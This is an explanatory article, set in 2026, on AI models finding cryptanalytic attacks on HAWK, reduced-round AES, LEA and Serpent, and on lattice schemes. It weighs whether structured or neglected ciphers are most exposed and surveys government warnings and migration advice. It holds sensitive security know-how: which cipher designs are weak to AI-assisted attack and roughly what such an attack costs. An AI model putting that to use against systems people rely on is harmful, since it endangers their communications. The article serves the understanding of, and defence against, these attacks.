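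The designer of a public-key scheme has far less freedom. The scheme needs a calculation that anyone can do quickly but only the owner of a secret, called a trapdoor, can reverse. People have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems. Green names factoring (on which RSA relies), the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, lattice problems and problems from coding theory. The neat structure of these problems makes the trapdoor possible, but an attacker may also find a way to exploit that structure.

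Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. The evidence for their hardness is that people have tried and failed to solve them. Green thinks too few people have tried, even for RSA, to rule out better attacks. He is least sure of lattices and codes, which he calls novel, though their use is newer than the mathematics. Robert McEliece proposed his code-based scheme in 1978. Pimpale (2026) similarly wrote in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might break.

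Green has two reasons for concern, neat structure and a lack of people trying to break the schemes. Only the structure distinguishes public-key schemes from symmetric ciphers, many of which have also had few people try to break them.

### Structure in HAWK, AES and lattices

HAWK fits the argument well because its designers used a structured ring to keep keys and signatures small, Mythos exploited a symmetry of that ring, and only a few specialists had worked on the underlying problem.

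The AES attack exploits the short formula behind the S-box, a neat piece of algebra in a supposedly messy cipher, so it looks like a counterexample. Ivezic wrote in June 2025 that cryptanalysts had been probing that formula for years. (The same article said that AI attacks "implementations and the people using them, never the math", which he now admits was wrong.) But because AES also mixes the bytes, Mythos could use the formula to remove only one guess. This suggests that a neat component helps an attacker only to the extent that the surrounding operations don't hide its structure.

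Anthropic's November work on lattices is a cleaner test because it covers structured and unstructured versions of similar problems. According to CIRG, the new quantum algorithm exploits the structure. Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream systems that lack it. This pattern is what one would expect from Green's reasoning, though the algorithm is so slow at real key sizes that the difference is still theoretical.

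He is confident in symmetric ciphers, but he didn't discuss schemes that use a messy core carelessly, which can still be broken. SpoC, one of the designs that models broke at full strength, is symmetric, and it failed because it mishandles empty messages.

### LEA, Serpent and the smaller gains

Anthropic's follow-up experiments were all on symmetric designs. The table sets them beside the AES attack.

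| Target | Rounds attacked | Best published attack | Mythos's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 inputs, 2^99 time | 2^105 inputs, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 time |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of inputs, 2^86 work | under 2^30 inputs, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2^70 pairs of inputs, 2^90 decryptions | practical, but no figures given |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | not given | not given | less than ten times better |

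The LEA result fits Green's view less well than the AES attack does. LEA has no S-box and no formula like the one in AES. It combines additions, bit rotations and XORs, which is the kind of mess Green describes, yet Mythos cut the data needed for an attack by a factor of at least 2^68, or about 300 billion billion.

Neither LEA nor Serpent is in danger, because these attacks leave 11 rounds of LEA and 26 of Serpent unbroken. The Serpent result doesn't narrow that cipher's safety margin, since Phuong Ha Nguyen, Hongjun Wu and Huaxiong Wang had already published an attack on 11 rounds in 2011, though it is far too slow to run. Mythos may have made large gains on fewer rounds because specialists usually compete to reach one more round and have less reason to make attacks on fewer rounds practical. Green's prediction still holds for full ciphers, but his expectation that more effort would gain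 little is wrong for some reduced-round versions.

Mythos's result on Poseidon, by contrast, was weaker than expected. Poseidon's designers built it for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, and kept its algebra unusually simple to make those proofs fast. By Green's reasoning, that simplicity should have made Poseidon the most exposed design in the table, but Mythos gained less than tenfold. Anthropic calls these experiments preliminary, so the model may not have searched for long.

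Anthropic promised in July to publish the full LEA results after more investigation, and hoped to release details of the others soon. It doesn't appear to have published a full paper on LEA or Serpent by early December. For LEA, the company still had to work out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover and how the attack extends to 14 rounds. Until it publishes, outsiders can't tell what share of keys the attack recovers.

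Some symmetric ciphers have much smaller security margins, meaning fewer rounds beyond the reach of the best known attack. Fluri and colleagues list the best known attacks on several widely used ciphers. The attack on ChaCha reaches seven of 20 rounds, while the one on Present-80, a cipher for small devices, reaches 29 of 31. The Present attack is only about twice as fast as trying every key and needs nearly all of the 2^64 possible inputs, so Present is not close to a practical break. But extending an attack by two more rounds would cover the full cipher, whereas attacks on ChaCha could advance several rounds and still leave it secure. If AI does weaken a full-strength symmetric cipher, it will more likely be one with a margin like Present's.

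### Ciphers that few people have studied

In *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Ivezic worries about secret ciphers in industrial and military products, national algorithms, ciphers for small devices and homemade designs. He writes that "HAWK and AES are the wrong things to worry about". Many of the ciphers on his list have stayed unbroken because no specialist thought them worth the time. Using a model to attack them requires only money, and Ivezic estimates that a publishable result takes about $100,000 and a week of running time. Anthropic likewise expects models to find important weaknesses soon in the "long tail" of ciphers, and says it has begun to audit other schemes. Both have a commercial interest in these claims, since Anthropic charges for its models and Ivezic's firm advises companies on replacing their cryptography.

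The best evidence for their view comes from SpoC and KINDI, whose shallow design flaws had gone unreported, probably because few people had read the designs closely. People have also found such flaws without AI. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue revealed that it had extracted the secret ciphers of TETRA, a radio system that many police forces use. It also revealed that one of the ciphers shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

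LEA, which Ivezic uses to demonstrate his claim, supports it less well, because LEA is an international standard with a public design and people had already attacked the same 13 rounds. Serpent supports it even less. It came second in the competition that produced AES, so it has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and Mythos still made a large gain on six rounds.

Ivezic is most concerned about proprietary ciphers, but nobody has yet published an AI attack on one. An attacker would first need the cipher's design, which someone usually has to extract from a chip or a program. Ivezic's price also leaves out the cost of failed projects and of checking.

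A fair test of whether models do better on less-studied ciphers would give a model the same time on famous and neglected ciphers of similar strength. Anthropic hasn't said how much it spent on each follow-up target. CryptanalysisBench comes closer because its tasks all have the same time limit, but nobody seems to have counted the earlier papers on each scheme and checked whether the models did better on schemes with few.

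The argument is still plausible without that test. It requires only that some neglected designs contain mistakes, and experience makes that nearly certain.

### Warnings about cryptography in use

The strongest support for Green may come from findings that almost nobody has seen. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies' discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the National Security Agency told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

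Anthropic and OpenAI added three days later that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses. Moving to those standards means replacing RSA and elliptic curves but keeping AES, so the weaknesses are very probably in public-key cryptography.

Soghoian has collected several attempts to identify the affected algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA flagged that the discovery may be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people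 to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. These accounts are unconfirmed, and neither the companies nor the government have said which algorithms the discoveries concern.

If the target turns out to be elliptic curves, that would support Green's emphasis on structure more than Ivezic's on neglect, because cryptographers have studied these curves since 1985 and much of the web relies on them for protection. It would also support Green's remark that too few people have tried to break even the older problems.

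### Good timing or a coming crisis

Green saw the timing as good news. Organisations were already replacing their public-key cryptography because of the threat from quantum computers, and NIST was still choosing some of the replacements. If a flaw turns up at this stage, a team loses its candidate but users aren't harmed, as happened with HAWK. In the best case, he wrote, the remaining mathematical problems survive and cryptographers gain real confidence in them.

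A practical attack on structured lattices would now affect real systems, because NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and companies have begun to use them. Many organisations also still depend on RSA and elliptic curves, which is why the December warnings were so urgent. But the timing would have been worse if these models had arrived ten years earlier, when there was no post-quantum standard to move to.

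Saarinen is hopeful for a simpler reason. He told the August workshop that "AI can't find bugs that aren't there", so security improves as people fix the ones it finds. This works well for software, which programmers can patch. In a public-key scheme, the "bug" may be a fast way to solve the problem on which the scheme relies. Larger keys help if the attack still takes exponential time, as with HAWK, but otherwise users need a scheme based on a different problem. Saarinen's point is true, but it reassures only people who already believe that most of these problems have no fast solution. He also expects that defending against AI will require new theory and proofs, some perhaps too complex for people to understand.

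Ling's worst case, in which AI breaks every human-designed system, cannot be literally true, because Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break the one-time pad. The pad combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. It is of little use on the internet because both sides must already share the key.

Green raised a less extreme possibility, that we live in "Minicrypt", one of five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. The worlds differ in how hard certain problems are. In Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible. Two parties with no shared secret could no longer agree on a key over an open line, as browsers and websites constantly do. Symmetric ciphers would survive, and so would digital signatures, because designers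 can build them from hash functions, which need no trapdoor. NIST already has a signature standard of this type, SLH-DSA, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 555 for HAWK-512.

For Ling's scenario to come true in practice, even ciphers and hash functions would have to fail. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a small step in that direction. But expressing the search for an AES-128 key as one of the logic problems the hypothesis covers takes thousands of variables, so an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables could still be slower than trying all 2^128 keys. Ling asked his colleagues to imagine the worst case and did not argue that it was likely. No published AI result weakens a mainstream symmetric cipher at full strength, so Minicrypt is the more plausible of the two bad outcomes.

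The hopeful view also depends on people publishing what AI finds, as they did with HAWK. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The agency had proposed requiring security clearances for any work that continues and getting a "first look" at the findings. Saarinen had already compared restrictions on closed American models to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If secrecy becomes normal, the lack of a published attack on a scheme will be weaker evidence that it is secure, because someone may have broken it in secret.

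### What changes for standards and users

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems. It also called on cryptographers to revisit their estimates of how long the older encryption will remain adequate, because "SI", the US administration's term for AI, is providing increasingly capable analysis tools. Soghoian says that NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring that encryption. He also points out that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only Anthropic's published lattice work. NIST doesn't appear to have said whether it will run AI models against its own candidates or expect designers to do so.

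Green's argument suggests that a laboratory with a limited budget would have more reason to start such testing with SNOVA than with FAEST. Of the eight signature schemes left on NIST's third-round list, UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA hide a trapdoor in a system of quadratic equations. MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA also add structure to shrink UOV's large keys, much as HAWK used its ring to keep keys small. SQIsign relies on the highly structured mathematics of isogenies. FAEST relies on AES, while MQOM and SDitH use random instances of general problems and need no trapdoor. These differences don't make any of the eight insecure.

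CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more varied public-key schemes, even if they are less efficient. That would reverse the preference for efficiency that took HAWK into the third round, and the loss of efficiency can be large. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme based on unstructured lattices that NIST considered but did not choose, has a public key of at least 9,616 bytes. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the structured-lattice standard that NIST chose, has an 800-byte public key. For those who adopt the current standards, CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

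In July Ivezic advised companies to keep their current algorithms and first list any non-standard cryptography they use. He also told them to ask suppliers how they would replace an algorithm that failed, and to pay for the ability to switch. The advice about suppliers and switching has become more pressing since the December warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Soghoian warns that organisations that rush could take important systems offline.

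An organisation that cannot replace all its cryptography at once has good reason to start with encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them when an attack becomes practical. Forged signatures are a future risk, as Ivezic notes, so replacing a signature key before anyone can forge with it prevents most of the harm.
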